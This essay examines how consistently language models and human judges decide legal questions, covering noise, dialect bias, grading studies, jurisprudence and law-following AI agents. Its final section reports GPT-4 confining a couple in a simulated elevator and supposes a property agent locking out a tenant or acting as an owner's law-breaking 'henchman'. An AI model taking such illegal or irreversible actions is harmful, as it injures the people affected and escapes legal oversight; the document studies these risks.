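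These figures are out of date, since the 12 models, which ranged from GPT-2 to an early GPT-4, all predate 2024. The trials were also artificial. A post about a bad dream is not evidence of a crime, so a model had only the defendant's style to go on. A real case file would contain relevant facts, which might leave less room for prejudice, but the dialect would still appear in letters, text messages and police interviews.

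The experiment matters more for how to test newer models. When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responded with only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant". But the adjectives the models linked most strongly to speakers of the dialect were all negative, such as "lazy" and "aggressive". Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor and found that training on human feedback had improved the open associations but had no clear effect on the hidden ones. A tester who only swapped names could miss this kind of bias, and would also have to rewrite the defendant's statement in another dialect without changing its meaning to detect it.

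## Are language models less consistent than human judges?

Human judges are also inconsistent, as defenders of AI judging often point out in response to findings like these. But a court has many judges who each decide a case once, while most experiments on models ask one model the same question many times. These two kinds of evidence measure different things, and comparing them requires separating the sources of variation.

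### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish three kinds of noise, their term for unwanted variation in judgment. *Level noise* is the difference between judges' averages, as when one judge is generally harsher than another. *Pattern noise* is the difference in how judges respond to particular kinds of case, as when one is especially hard on violence and another on fraud. *Occasion noise* is the difference between one judge's answers to the same case on different days.

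Suppose two judges, Abbott and Brennan, each sentence the same two offenders twice, and by the second time have forgotten the first. The table gives their sentences in months.

| Judge | Fraud, day 1 | Fraud, day 2 | Assault, day 1 | Assault, day 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott | 23 | 29 | 43 | 49 | 36 |
| Brennan | 19 | 25 | 23 | 29 | 24 |

The overall average is 30 months, so each judge's level is 6 months away from it. If level were the only difference, Abbott would be 12 months harsher on both offenders. Averaged over the two days, Abbott is only 4 months harsher on the fraud and 20 months harsher on the assault, which means that pattern noise moves each sentence by 4 months. The day moves it by another 3. These amounts combine as squares:

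6² + 4² + 3² = 61 ≈ 7.8².

A typical sentence is therefore about 7.8 months from the average for that offender. (The book counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise, which would then be √(4² + 3²) = 5 months.) Squaring gives the largest source disproportionate weight, so if each judge were perfectly consistent from day to day, the total would fall only from 7.8 to 7.2 months.

The same division applies to models. Level noise appears when one model finds for landlords more often than another. Pattern noise appears when two models lean in different directions on different types of case. Occasion noise appears when the same model decides the same case differently from one run to the next, and a harmless change of wording affects a model much as the time of day might affect a judge. Most of the instability described so far is occasion noise, including the split appeals that one model decided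 both ways, whereas most of the evidence about judges concerns level noise.

### How far apart judges are

Asylum cases are useful for measuring level noise because a clerk assigns them at random, so officials in the same office should get a similar mix over time. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analyzed about 133,000 decisions by 884 US asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another granted it to 88%. If their caseloads were comparable, the two judges would have decided at least 83% of those cases differently.

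Those two judges were the extremes, but others also differed widely. Half of the Miami judges granted asylum to Colombians at rates more than 50% above or below the court's average. In one regional asylum office, officers' grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged from 0% to 68%. *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, by TRAC, a data project at Syracuse University, reports that outcomes later came to depend even more on the individual judge.

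Federal sentencing shows smaller differences. Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, compared the average sentences of judges in the same district office who drew comparable caseloads. In 1986–87, two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. The Federal Sentencing Guidelines took effect in November 1987. They set sentencing ranges in a grid of 258 boxes, and the longest sentence in each box is only 25% above the shortest. In 1988–93, the difference between judges was about 11%, or 3.9 months. It shrank less in months than in percent because sentences got longer. The published figures imply that the average rose from roughly 29 months to 35. Congress was also introducing mandatory minimum sentences in those years, so the Guidelines may not explain the whole reduction.

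Comparing judges' average sentences misses pattern noise. If Abbott gave two years for fraud and four for assault, and Brennan did the opposite, their averages could be identical even though they disagreed about every offender. Detecting this requires giving several judges the same file. Anderson and colleagues describe a 1974 experiment that did so with 50 federal judges in and around New York. In one case the harshest judge imposed 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, while the most lenient imposed three years. The disagreement was not limited to a few unusual judges, and experienced judges agreed with their colleagues no more than new judges did.

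The gap between 3 and 20 years isn't comparable to the 17% figure, though it looks far worse. The first is the difference between the two most extreme of 50 judges on one file, and would probably have been smaller with ten judges. The second is the difference between two typical judges, averaged over many files.

French custody cases offer less direct evidence of pattern noise. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) used 18,937 appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. Zambrano trained some prediction programs on a single judge's past rulings and a general one on the rulings of many judges. The single-judge programs scored up to 92.85% on F1, a measure of accuracy, against 82.63% for the general program, which had 20 to 100 times as many rulings to learn from. The single-judge programs did not predict other judges' rulings well, as we would expect if each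 judge has stable habits. But some of the difference may be level noise. Mothers won 67% of these rulings overall, and a judge who nearly always chose the mother would be very easy to predict.

This evidence probably makes judges look worse than they are. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017), in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, reviewed the research and found that scholars tend to look for judges' failings. They also note that appeal courts usually decide unanimously, and that no study gives a usable estimate of how many cases are distorted by politics, prejudice or other misjudgments.

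### The hungry judges

Occasion noise is hard to measure in people, because a judge who receives the same file twice is likely to remember it. Researchers instead look for irrelevant circumstances that vary from hour to hour. In the most famous attempt, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analyzed 1,112 parole rulings by eight Israeli judges on 50 days, each divided into three sessions by two food breaks. The share of favorable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero over a session and returned to about 65% after the break.

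The result became a standard argument for using software in courts, since machines do not get hungry. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, objects that the evidence is too weak to support that argument. The study's inference depends on cases being heard in random order. Two critics who interviewed people involved in the hearings found that prisoners without lawyers usually came last in a session, and such prisoners are less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they controlled for legal representation, but they did not report whether it became smaller.

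The effect is also implausibly large. The drop measures 1.96 on the scale psychologists use to compare effects, where 0.8 counts as large. A replication project involving 23 laboratories estimated the effect of mental fatigue, the suggested cause, at 0.04.

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed how a judge who never gets tired could produce the same pattern. Favorable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavorable ones 5.2. A judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will therefore tend to leave the favorable ones until afterward. In Glöckner's simulation, 36% of all cases deserve a favorable ruling. With five minutes left in a session, only 12% of those cases would still fit, compared with 46% of the others. The share of favorable rulings among the cases that fit is then

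(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 13%.

In the simulation, the rate of favorable rulings falls from 36% to 13% purely through scheduling. The simulation assumes that judges can roughly guess how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file, but Danziger and colleagues maintain that the judges knew nothing about the next case. Even if Glöckner is right, hunger may still have had an effect, though it could be much smaller than it looked.

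*Ramadan fasting increases leniency in judges from Pakistan and India* (Mehmood, Seror and Chen, 2023), a much larger study covering about half a million cases and 10,000 judges, found instead that more intense fasting made Muslim judges acquit more often. A religious fast involves more than hunger, so this doesn't disprove the Israeli result, but it makes it hard to believe that hungry judges are harsh as a general rule.

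The findings on the order of evidence are firmer because the experimenters controlled the order. In the comparison by Bessis and colleagues, changing it shifted people's judgments more than GPT-5.2's. We don't know how often an experienced judge would reverse a verdict on a second reading of the same file, though anyone can measure this for a model in an afternoon.

### Giving judges and models the same case

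A few researchers have compared judges and models on identical materials. The first experiment initially tested people. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) asked 31 US federal judges and 91 students from elite law schools to decide the same appeal, which came from a real war crimes prosecution in the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. The judges' decisions depended on how sympathetic the defendant seemed but not on precedent, while the students' decisions showed the opposite pattern.

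*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o. The model followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as the students had, and no prompt Posner and Saran tried made it decide more like the judges. They call it a *formalist*, a decision-maker that applies the legal rules and disregards everything else.

If precedent should change a verdict and sympathy should not, GPT-4o passed both tests and the judges as a group failed both. Posner and Saran nevertheless favor the judges, arguing that their apparent weakness is a strength because they can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad outcome. Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, quotes this argument with some amusement. Posner and Saran add that GPT-4o decided nearly as students do, so unless students are better judges than professionals, GPT-4o must be the worse judge.

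The first argument has some force, but only where departing from the rule improves the outcome. It is not clear that a judge avoids a bad outcome by favoring a likable defendant over an unlikable one in the same legal position. The second argument assumes that judges' experience explains the difference, but the students may have read the precedents more carefully. The 31 judges were also spread over four versions of the case, or about eight per version, so a few different votes could have changed the result.

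*Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) reports a larger experiment, in which 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident. The judges had to work out which state's law applied, using either a fixed rule that chooses the law of the place where the accident happened or a looser standard that looks for the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Unlike the smaller experiment, this one found no effect of sympathy, and it found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions. In a summary posted by Lutzi (2023), Klerman and Spamann add that judges were less predictable than expected even when the rule seemed clear. Some who were supposed to apply the looser standard tended to follow the old fixed rule.

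Posner and Saran later tested a newer model, GPT-5, on a choice-of-law problem of this kind. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, reports that GPT-5 applied the rules with complete consistency and made no mistakes, while the human judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes made factual or legal errors.

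This is the best direct evidence that a model can be more consistent than judges, and it is persuasive for questions with a fairly clear legal answer. It does not settle the comparison, because the spread of verdicts among 61 different judges includes level, pattern and occasion noise, while repeated runs of one model contain only occasion noise. A fair test would compare 61 judges with 61 different models, or repeated runs of one model with repeated verdicts from one judge who had forgotten the case each time.

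Consistency also depends on how hard the question is. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used appeals that had divided the judges, and even the most consistent of the older models they tested gave both answers on more than a tenth of the questions. Nobody seems to have asked sitting judges to decide those summaries, let alone decide them twice. GPT-5 may well do better than judges on the car accident case and still give both answers in the case about Rivera's piano lessons.

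### Models that disagree with each other

A comparison between different models does exist for one question, when to break a contract, and the models disagreed greatly. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* (Rizner and Krzus, 2025) collected 158,388 answers from five leading models. Suppose a seller has promised a machine to one buyer, and a second buyer offers much more. The seller could break the first contract, compensate the first buyer in full and still make more money. Some legal theorists call this an *efficient breach* and see nothing wrong with it. Others hold that paying damages does not make it acceptable to break a promise.

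In the basic version of the question, GPT-5 recommended breach 100% of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9%. According to Rizner's summary, every model correctly calculated that breach became profitable at about $2,001, so arithmetic doesn't explain the gap. The models apparently differed in whether they treated a profitable breach as acceptable, or in how cautious their advice was.

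Each of the two models at the extremes was also very consistent with itself. Two runs of GPT-5 would never disagree in this condition, and two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 would disagree at most 2 × 0.039 × 0.961 ≈ 7.5% of the time. But one run of each would disagree 96% of the time. A company that tested either model by repeating its prompts would have found almost no variation, and would not have learned that a competitor using the other model was getting the opposite advice.

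Rizner and Krzus also found something like pattern noise. When they told the models to act as the client's attorney, Claude Opus 4.1 recommended breach 24.4 percentage points more often and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21.0 points less often. GPT-5 recommended breach 100% of the time with or without the instruction. If those shifts apply to the basic version of the question, the gap between Claude and Gemini shrinks from 67 points to 22. A law firm that has tuned a role prompt on one model therefore can't assume that the prompt will even shift another model's recommendations in the same direction.

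When a clause fixed the damages in advance, models advised breach more often, by 8.9 points on average and by 19.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. People react the same way, apparently because a stated price makes breach feel permitted. This effect is harder to call inconsistency, because an agreed price for non-performance may be a decent reason to think both parties accepted the possibility.

The models in the experiment were giving advice, and they would probably agree much more often if they were judging the case. A court applies law to decide whether the seller owes damages, while a client deciding whether to breach makes a partly moral choice. The five models also date from 2025, and newer ones may agree more or less. Still, the 96-point gap between models is larger than even the 83-point gap between the two Miami judges, and the models had identical facts.

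### One model and ten thousand tenants

A court that replaces its judges with a single model removes level noise, because no other judge remains to differ from it, but keeps whatever made that model different from the others. If Abbott sentenced everyone, no offender could complain of drawing the wrong judge. But Abbott's severity, which had been part of the noise between judges, would become a bias affecting everyone, and the average sentence for the two crimes would rise from 30 months to 36.

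Suppose 50 judges share 10,000 eviction disputes a year, 200 each. One judge tends to interpret leases against tenants, so 10% of the tenants in that courtroom, or 20 people, lose cases they would otherwise have won. If a single model with the same tendency decided all the disputes, 1,000 tenants would lose this way, five times the number of cases any one judge hears in a year.

The scatter among judges is not a benefit in itself, though. Wrongly evicting one tenant is just as serious when a more lenient judge wrongly lets another stay. Kahneman and colleagues stress that errors in opposite directions add up instead of canceling out. Fifty judges with strong, opposing biases could easily wrong more people than one model with a mild bias.

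Differences between judges make it possible to notice when one is unusual. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues could identify the judge who granted 5% of Colombian claims as unusual because others in the same building granted far more. If every applicant had faced that judge, the 5% grant rate would have seemed to reflect the claims rather than the judge. Using a single model everywhere removes this comparison, unless someone runs a second model or a panel of people alongside it.

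Appeal, the other protection people usually cite, does not reach most cases. Rachlinski and Wistrich note that trial courts alone decide more than 80% of them. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues wanted more effective and independent appellate review in asylum cases because the existing review was failing to even out the results. Appeal is also poorly suited to correcting a model's small, steady biases. An appeal court has no reason to change one slightly long prison sentence, and would have to look at thousands of cases together to see a pattern. If the same model decided the appeal, it might repeat the bias.

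A further risk of concentrating decisions in one model is that whoever controls it can change every verdict at once. A government that wants harsher rulings from 50 judges has to persuade, replace or intimidate many of them. Winter, who has written a chapter on AI and judicial decision-making, thinks solutions to discrimination and opacity are available or in sight, but finds it unclear how judicial independence could be protected. An ordinary software update raises a milder version of the problem, because it could change how the court interprets leases even though the law has not changed.

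### A judge that anyone can test

The opposing argument is that a model can be tested and corrected in ways a judge cannot. A tester can give it the same file 1,000 times, or change only the defendant's name, and the model will keep no memory of the previous version. *LLMs on Trial* built 177,100 versions of its judgments. No court would let anyone do that to its judges. Zambrano reports that judges tend to take offense at the suggestion, and considers it impractical to run an experiment that gives judges the same case in realistic conditions. The American experiments show that some judges will take part, but only once each and in groups of a few dozen.

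Correction could also be faster with a model. Reducing the gap between two typical federal judges from 17% to 11% took an act of Congress, a new commission and a 258-box grid. A single model's habits affect every case, which makes it dangerous, but it also means that a provider that found the model adding 5% to one group's sentences could in principle retrain it and fix the problem in every courtroom that week.

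A model's stated reasons can leave out what influenced it, as in the loan decisions that religion affected. Posner pointed out in the lecture that judicial opinions also give an "official story" of decisions the judges may have reached on other grounds. Paired tests can expose the influence on a model, but a litigant who suspects a judge usually has only the opinion to examine.

This argument supports testing models more than it supports relying on them now. It holds only if somebody tests the exact version in use, repeats the tests enough that noise doesn't hide the bias, and has the power to insist on a repair. Repairs can also fail, as Posner and Saran's prompts did with GPT-4o. Posner wanted someone to hold responsible when he told the lecture audience about close calls, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Virginia could remove Judge Shull for tossing a coin in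 a custody case, and the parties knew whom to complain about.

Correcting a model also requires agreement on the right answer. If the courts have settled the law, a tester can measure how far a model departs from it. But lawyers have disagreed about efficient breach for over a century, so a tester can measure the 96-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on that question but can't determine which model needs correcting. Someone has to decide that before changing either model, and the decision will then apply to every client who asks.

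## Is a steady answer to a hard legal question always better?

Judging whether GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1 is wrong about efficient breach requires assuming that the question has a right answer. Legal philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether hard legal questions have right answers. Their disagreement affects how to interpret a model that finds for Holt in 60% of runs and for Rivera in 40%. The split might reflect unsettled law, or the model might often be wrong.

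### Hart: some questions are open until someone decides them

Hart held that a rule can leave a question without an answer. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he returns to the ban on vehicles in the park and asks whether it covers an electric toy car. The people who made the rule wanted quiet and were willing to exclude cars and buses to get it. They never considered whether quiet matters more than children's play, so a judge has no earlier decision to discover and has to weigh the two interests, making what Hart calls a "choice between open alternatives".

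More careful drafting can't prevent this, because no legislator can foresee every combination of facts. Hart also warned against fixing a word's meaning once and applying that meaning everywhere. That makes the law predictable, but it decides future cases before anyone knows what they involve. If "business" always meant regular paid work, Rivera's dispute would be easy to settle, but the novelist at the kitchen table would also have to leave.

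The judge's choice is still limited, because the judge must be able to defend the new case as similar enough to the clear ones in relevant respects. According to Shaw's *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*, Hart argued in 1956 that discretion lies between choosing arbitrarily and applying a definite rule.

### Dworkin: hard questions nearly always have a right answer

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin took the opposite view. In *No Right Answer?* (1978), he imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tom sues to enforce it. Few of the legislators had thought about Sunday contracts, and the public is divided about them.

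Lawyers treat every contract as either valid or not valid. If they are right, either Tom or Tim is entitled to win, even if nobody can prove which. Historians are also unsure whether Richard III murdered the princes, but that doesn't mean the question has no answer.

A skeptic will ask what could make a legal answer true if reasonable lawyers still disagree once they know all the facts. Dworkin replies with a game in which people make claims about David Copperfield that go beyond what Dickens wrote. A claim counts as true if it explains the events of the novel better than its denial does. Competent players will sometimes disagree and can't prove their claims scientifically, but they have real reasons for them. Dworkin thinks law works similarly. Holt should win if that result fits better with the best justification of the settled law on leases. Ties are possible, but Dworkin expects them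 to be very rare in a developed legal system.

This argument shows that disagreement among lawyers doesn't prove that a question is open, but it doesn't prove that Rivera's question has an answer. That depends on whether lawyers argue the way the game describes, which Dworkin accepts is a question of fact about each legal system.

### What a 60/40 split would mean

If Dworkin is right, the split is an error rate. The model is wrong in 40% of runs if Holt should win, and in 60% if Rivera should. Making the model steady might help or hurt. Let q be the probability that its more common verdict is the right one. A single run is then right with probability

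0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,

while a model that always gives its more common verdict is right with probability q. Steadiness therefore improves accuracy only if q is above 50%. When q is 70%, it raises the chance of a correct verdict from 54% to 70%. When q is 40%, it lowers the chance from 48% to 40%. On the split appeals, the older models agreed with the courts only about half the time, so if the courts were right, steadiness alone would have gained little.

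If Hart is right and the question is open, neither verdict is an error. But a split doesn't show that the question is open. It may come from rounding in the chip's arithmetic, and on the split appeals it depended heavily on which model was used. Before treating the split as a sign of an open question, we would want to know that lawyers also disagree and that both sets of reasons are defensible.

Hart's view also gives no support to a model that keeps giving both answers. A judge who decides about the toy car makes the rule more definite. Hart compares courts that follow precedent to agencies with power to make rules, at least where the existing rules don't settle the case. So after the first piano teacher loses, the question is settled for the next one in the same position. A model that decides afresh each time never settles it, and in 100 identical disputes about 60 landlords would win and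 40 would lose. Dworkin would regard either the 40 or the 60 verdicts as mistakes, while Hart would regard the first verdict as a legitimate choice that the later ones should have followed.

### What a steady answer can hide

A steady answer can hide a slant, like the one that *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* found, and it can also hide that there was a choice to make. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses its title phrase for cases where a term has several legitimate meanings and a model picks one, bypassing the deliberation and argument through which people would normally settle the meaning. In the trampoline case, "landscaping" could mean making land look better, maintaining its natural features or altering the environment more generally. A judge would compare these readings and defend one in public, where others could criticize or appeal the decision.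 The model just answered that a trampoline can be landscaping or, when prompted differently, that it can't.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that judges also have to pick one meaning. But they think models are different because so many people put their questions to the same few systems, often take the reply as final, and have no identifiable author to challenge.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also argue that agreement between models can be worse than disagreement. In an experiment they discuss, models disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what counts as a benefit to humanity. The experimenters proposed tightening the rules, or the way models interpret them, until the disagreement disappeared. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that reasonable people also disagree about what benefits humanity, so unanimous models would create a false impression that only one reading is correct.

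This argument is conceptual, and the paper does not measure how often the harm occurs. Nor is the argument a reason to prefer random answers. A model that finds for Holt in 60% of runs still gives each user one confident verdict, so Rivera learns no more about the other reading from it than from a perfectly steady model.

### The examiner no model agreed with

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a mock Thai bar exam. Three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 essay answers out of ten. Each grader had the question, the official grading regulation, a reference answer and the candidate's essay.

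Three of the essays reached the right conclusion about whether a company owed money on a deal, but didn't cite the section on good faith that decided the point. Under the regulation, a correct conclusion earns 0 or 1 if the reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if it is good. It doesn't specify which range applies when the candidate leaves out a decisive section. Examiner A treated the omission as fatal, but B and C thought the rest of the reasoning made up for it.

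| Essay | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contested essay | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Second contested essay | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Third contested essay | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| An essay on another question | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6 |

The three models in the table identified the missing section every time but gave A's point less weight. Across the three contested essays, 22 of the 26 models had an average mark of 5 or more, which Akarajaradwong and colleagues count as in or near the range of B and C. Only 16 of those 22 were within the range itself, which runs from 6 to 8. Three models fell between the two groups. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to A, with marks of 5.5, 1 and 0.5, so it marked two essays strictly but not the third.

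A standard agreement score would have made this look like a strength. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the three models in the table scored 0.77 and the examiners 0.36. Without the three contested essays, the models scored 0.79 and the examiners 0.73. So most of the models' apparent advantage came from essays on which they left out a reading that a qualified examiner held. Repeating the test would not have revealed the missing readings either, because Claude 4.6 Opus gave almost the same marks in three further runs.

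The study is small, and all three contested essays answer the same question. We also don't know how common A's view is. If a third of Thai examiners shared it, a random panel of 26 would almost certainly include some of them. If only 5% did, the panel would include none of them about a quarter of the time (0.95²⁶ ≈ 26%). So the results show that models can all miss a defensible reading, but they don't show that models miss it more often than examiners would.

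### Rules or justice, but seldom both

A model can also give steady answers because it ignores part of the case. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Their six experiments included about 50,000 decisions in which following the rule conflicted with doing justice in the particular case.

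People balanced law and justice, but the models largely ignored justice when instructed to follow the law and disregarded the rules when instructed to do justice. Suppose Rivera is seriously ill and has nowhere else to live. Such a model would probably evict Rivera if instructed to follow the law and ignore the lease if instructed to do justice. Each answer would be steady, but whoever wrote the instruction would in effect have decided the case.

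Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. Telling the models to consider sympathy for a party, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, though still far more rigid than people. The result for precedents seems to conflict with Posner and Saran's finding that precedent strongly affected GPT-4o. Perhaps a precedent changes little when the model is already following a clear rule.

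The models' decisions also varied far less than people's, partly because there were only three models and many people. All three models are now old, and current ones may behave differently.

Ignoring hardship is sometimes right. If the law makes Rivera's illness irrelevant, a judge who considers it treats the next, healthier tenant unfairly. But some legal standards require a judge to consider hardship, and a model that can't weigh it against the rule will consistently misapply those standards. *AI and the Law*, which describes Katz's research, therefore proposes judging such systems on sensitivity as well as accuracy, consistency, bias and persuasiveness.

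### Why a judge may not toss a coin

A random verdict is still unacceptable. It resembles Judge Shull's coin toss, and Blair-Stanek and Van Durme quote a legal scholar who ranks deciding a case this way "among the most serious forms of judicial misconduct".

If the arguments in a case are evenly balanced, deciding it by coin toss gives each party the same chance and takes almost no time or money. But a judge can't know that the arguments are balanced without working through them, and the option of tossing a coin makes it easy to stop early. A coin toss also gives the loser no explanation for the result, leaves an appeal court nothing to review, and creates no principle for the next case.

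Unlike a coin, a model gives reasons, and it can give sound ones for opposite verdicts. Those reasons explain why a verdict for Holt is defensible, but not why Holt won rather than Rivera, since another run on the same text might have produced an equally good opinion for Rivera. Human judges may also decide differently on different days, but a judge is trying to reach the better answer and can be held responsible for the choice. An operator who knows that a model splits 60/40 and issues the first verdict anyway has chosen to decide the case by chance.

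Hart's chapter compares law with sport. In an ordinary game, the scorer's ruling is final, but the scorer has to apply the scoring rule, so the players can work out the score themselves and say when the scorer got it wrong. If the score is whatever the scorer chooses, the players can only predict the next ruling. Similarly, if a model drew its verdicts at random, Rivera's lawyer could estimate the odds but could not use a better reading of the lease to show that the draw was wrong.

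Fixing the seed so that Holt always wins would treat later tenants alike, but it would not supply a reason for the result. Rivera is owed one decision, on grounds that the decision-maker is willing to apply to the next tenant. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, go further, arguing that using models to find ordinary meaning is illegitimate even if they predict it well, because it replaces the judge's own decision with a prediction of many people's opinions. Their objection is strongest where Hart thinks the law does not settle the answer, since someone with authority then has to choose.

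### Reporting a split without acting on it

A model can be uncertain without deciding at random. A historian who is 60% sure that Richard was guilty writes one book that gives the evidence on both sides and explains the doubt, instead of six books for his guilt and four against it.

A model advising Rivera could do the same by setting out the strongest reading for each side and how often its runs favored each. Rivera could then decide whether to settle. But the 60% would not be Holt's chance of winning in court unless someone had checked such figures against the results of many real cases. If the model assists a judge, it can report the split and leave the judge to decide once and give reasons.

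Disagreement can also show where a rule needs work. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation system that applies several paraphrases of the same policy to each case. If the verdicts conflict, the case goes to the people who write the policy. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) does something similar for legislation. Nine models each translated ten provisions of EU law into formal logic, and software then searched for cases where the translations gave different results. A model described those cases in plain language for legal review.

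Both methods can detect only disagreement in the models' judgments. In the Thai exam, a system that sent essays to a person whenever Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro differed by more than two marks would have sent the last essay in the table, on which the examiners nearly agreed. It would not have sent the first contested essay, which the examiners gave 1, 7 and 8.

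## Why does unstable interpretation matter for AI agents meant to obey the law?

A model that advises Rivera can report a 60/40 split and leave the decision to someone else, but an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, has to act. Suppose Holt tells an AI property-management agent to get Rivera out by the end of the month. The agent could send a notice to leave, cancel Rivera's door code or let the flat to another tenant. Some of these steps may be illegal, and the agent may take all of them before any lawyer considers whether they are legal.

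### The proposal and what it expects of law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions, even when ordered to take them by the person they work for. It contrasts these law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which serve their owner loyally and break the law when the benefit is worth the risk. Older proposals had programmers translate a few legal rules into code, but this one relies on models' ability to read statutes and judgments in ordinary language.

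They care most that agents obey the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence. They don't ask agents to obey every law perfectly. They think the case for requiring obedience is strongest for agents that exercise government power, because immunity rules often protect officials and the state from lawsuits.

One reason to choose law over a list of good values is that private companies now write most of the principles that guide models, while democracies make law in public, as *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper treats obedience to law as a lower bound on good behavior. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) adds that legal prohibitions tend to be clearer than moral ones and that courts can settle disputes about what they mean. On this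 view, law is a public constraint, so Rivera can read the rules and foresee what Holt's agent will refuse to do without knowing anything about the agent or Holt's instructions.

Unstable interpretation can violate Lon Fuller's requirement that officials act in line with the announced rules. In *The Morality of Law*, Fuller describes a kind of bargain in which a government announces the rules it will apply and citizens can then plan around them. The bargain fails if officials apply something else, and Fuller lists mistaken interpretation among the causes, along with bribery and prejudice. If a benefits agency's AI agent granted a claim on one run and denied it on the next, the agency would fail the requirement even if both decisions were defensible, because applicants could not tell from the published rules what it would do.

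Fuller's requirement applies to Holt's agent only by analogy, because the agent is not an official. But if its developer sells it as an agent that follows the law, Rivera has a similar interest in its behavior matching the law.

### The argument, premise by premise

Unstable interpretation threatens this plan in the following way:

1. The law restrains an agent only through the agent's own reading of it.
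2. That reading changes with legally irrelevant features.
3. The user controls many of those features.
4. So the law restrains the agent less than its text suggests.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4, now an old model, operated an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. These laws forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. During a lockdown for a deadly virus, a couple asked to go to the lobby, and GPT-4 locked them in the elevator to keep them safe. When told later that some time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that further confinement might do more harm than good. Asimov's laws forbid both the harm of confinement and the harm of exposure to the virus, so the outcome depended on how GPT-4 weighed them.

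In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) argues that models already act like judges when they interpret language and choose between actions. Unlike an agent, a judge hears both sides, and a higher court can correct the judge's reading. He et al. note that the methods for training models to follow written principles include no comparable review.

The word "only" in the first premise is too strong, though. If the company that runs the electronic lock demands a court order before it cancels a code, Holt's agent can't lock Rivera out, whatever it concludes about the lease. Kolt and colleagues suggest similar controls, such as requiring agents to get the same approvals as people before using medical or financial databases. A filter that screens the agent's actions helps less if it is another language model reading the same rule.

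The agent could also ask a lawyer. O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to do this in hard cases, but asking about every legal question would make them far less efficient. So the agent has to recognize which cases are hard, and it may not be able to tell from a single confident run.

Alternatively, the agent could predict what a court would decide instead of trusting its own view of the law. O'Keefe and colleagues find this appealing because an agent that acted on its own unorthodox theories could destabilize the legal order. But a model's predictions can vary between runs as much as its opinions can. Many rules that bind the executive branch are also unlikely ever to reach a court. And some accurate predictions shouldn't count, because an agent that could bribe the judge or hide the evidence might correctly predict a win even though its conduct was illegal.

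The evidence for the second premise is much stronger for models' answers than for agents' actions, because most experiments on legal instability asked a model to name a winner, choose a sentence or rate the probability of guilt. An agent can look up the statute and read the whole lease, which may make its conclusions steadier. But it also takes many more steps, so its reasoning has more chances to diverge, and it may never consider a legal question at all.

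Many of those experiments also deliberately used hard cases, while most compliance questions are probably easy. In many places, a landlord cannot legally lock a tenant out without a court order, even if the lease allows it. Holt's agent can therefore refuse to cancel the door code without deciding whether piano lessons are a business. The share of easy questions surely differs between an agent that books flights and one that manages evictions.

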